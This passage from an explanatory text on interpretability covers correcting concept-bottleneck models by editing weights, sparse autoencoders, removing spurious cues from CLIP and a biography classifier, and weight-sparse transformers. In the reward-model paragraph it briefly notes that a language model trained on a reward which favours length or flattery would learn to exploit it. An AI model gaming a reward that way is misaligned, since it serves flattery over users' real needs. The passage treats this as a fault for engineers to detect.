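M-CBM's main advantage for finding unexpected faults is that nobody has to think of the concept first. If the network has learned to detect a hospital tag, the tag could appear among the candidates. GPT-4.1 would still have to recognize it in the example images, much as Wong and colleagues' annotators had to recognize patterns in photographs.

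### Correcting errors by editing weights

Named concepts also let people repair a model by hand. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a small study of this on ImageNet, in which the researchers divided the model's errors into four kinds:

- The image has a wrong or ambiguous label.
- The model has no concept for the difference that matters, such as a fine pattern that separates two species of snake.
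- A concept's score is wrong for the image.
- The scores look right, but the final layer weighs them badly.

Only the last kind requires new weights. The researchers looked for a concept that was strongly active in the misclassified image and mattered to the true class but not to the predicted one. They raised its weight for the true class by Δ and lowered it for the predicted class by the same amount. For example, they used the concept "a green color" to correct the model's labelling of a grasshopper as a cricket.

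In the example of the lemon in a glass of water, from the section on misclassifications, the network gave "goldfish" a score of 2.35 and "lemon" a score of 1.99, and the feature for pitted peel had an activation of 0.8. With Δ = 0.25, the score for "lemon" rises by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 to 2.19 and the score for "goldfish" falls by the same amount to 2.15, so the answer becomes "lemon". The choice of concept matters because a picture of a goldfish without any pitted peel keeps its old scores. But the edit doesn't change the weights for water, so the network still has the reliance on water that caused the error.

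The researchers found five helpful edits, which changed 10 of the final layer's 4.5 million weights. Together the edits corrected 38 predictions and made 17 others wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. On the 500 validation images from the ten classes involved, accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points. However, the researchers picked edits that helped and reported the gain on validation images, so it could be smaller on new photographs. They also did the editing themselves, and the study doesn't show how well or how quickly other people would do it.

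When a concept's score is wrong, a person can correct the score instead of the weights. In one photograph, the model detected a hat that wasn't there and predicted "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. Setting the score for "a hat" to zero changed the prediction to "strainer", which was correct. This corrects the prediction for that image only, whereas a new weight applies to every image.

In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) make such corrections more precise by mapping where each concept appears in an image. To train the maps, they circle one part of an image at a time in red and use CLIP to measure how well each concept fits the circled part. With a sparse final layer, their model reached 75.32% accuracy on ImageNet, about one percentage point above a sparse layer on the original features.

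The researchers used the maps to investigate a traffic light that the model had labelled a parking meter. In the region around the lights, the model had mostly detected concepts related to signs, which had no connection to the class "traffic light". Raising the scores for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the answer. This is a good way to find where the model went wrong, but the correction proves little, because the researchers chose two concepts that already counted towards "traffic light" and raising them was bound to help that class. A still photograph also cannot show the ability to change colour, so the score for that concept must come from something else in the image.

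### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active for any one input. For a list of activations *a*, it computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^{\top}(a-b_D)+b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D^{\top}h + b_D$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimize

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

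averaged over the training data. The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat a$ resemble the original activations, and the L1 penalty makes most of the new features *h* zero. The hope is that a unit which responds to both snow and dogs will split into one feature for each.

A sparse decision layer penalizes weights, while a sparse autoencoder penalizes activations, so an autoencoder feature may have a weight for every class and still contribute nothing to most predictions. M-CBM uses both kinds of sparsity, but its autoencoder has at most four times as many features as the network because labelling more concepts would cost too much.

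In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used these features to remove spurious cues from CLIP. Switching off selected features improved results on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the misleading cues are the background and the person's sex, respectively. It also helped against typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object misleads the model about what the object is. Only about 10 to 15% of either CLIP's own units or the autoencoder features could steer the output precisely, but the autoencoder provided thousands more that could.

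The clearest case of debugging in a language model involves a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained it on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. They examined the autoencoder features that most affected its answers and switched off those that a person judged irrelevant to the profession. This removed most of the reliance on gender without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses. Switching off the model's ordinary units worked less well, even when the researchers used balanced data to help choose them. The researchers planted an obvious fault, so the study is stronger evidence that people can repair a classifier this way than that they would discover an unfamiliar fault.

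*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a similar design to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward model computes its score from autoencoder features, so an engineer can see which ones raised the reward for an answer and adjust their influence. A feature that rewarded length or flattery would be a fault worth looking for, because a language model trained on the scores would learn to exploit it.

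Simpler methods may find the same faults as sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary ones built directly on a language model's activations. They tested cases with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. The autoencoder classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Autoencoders also seemed useful for spotting spurious correlations and poor data, but the researchers got similar results without them. A plain linear classifier is therefore a reasonable first choice, with an autoencoder reserved for when the aim is to read the features as well as predict.

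### Networks that are sparse throughout

None of these methods explains how a network computes its features. A sparse last layer can show that the score for "goldfish" depends on water, but not how the network combines edges, colours and textures to detect water. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make those earlier steps readable too. They trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then kept only the parts a model needed for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These parts often had recognizable roles and few enough connections for a person to follow. Sparser weights made the models less capable, although the loss was smaller in larger models, and the researchers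 had not yet managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse decision layer avoids most of this loss because it changes only the last step.
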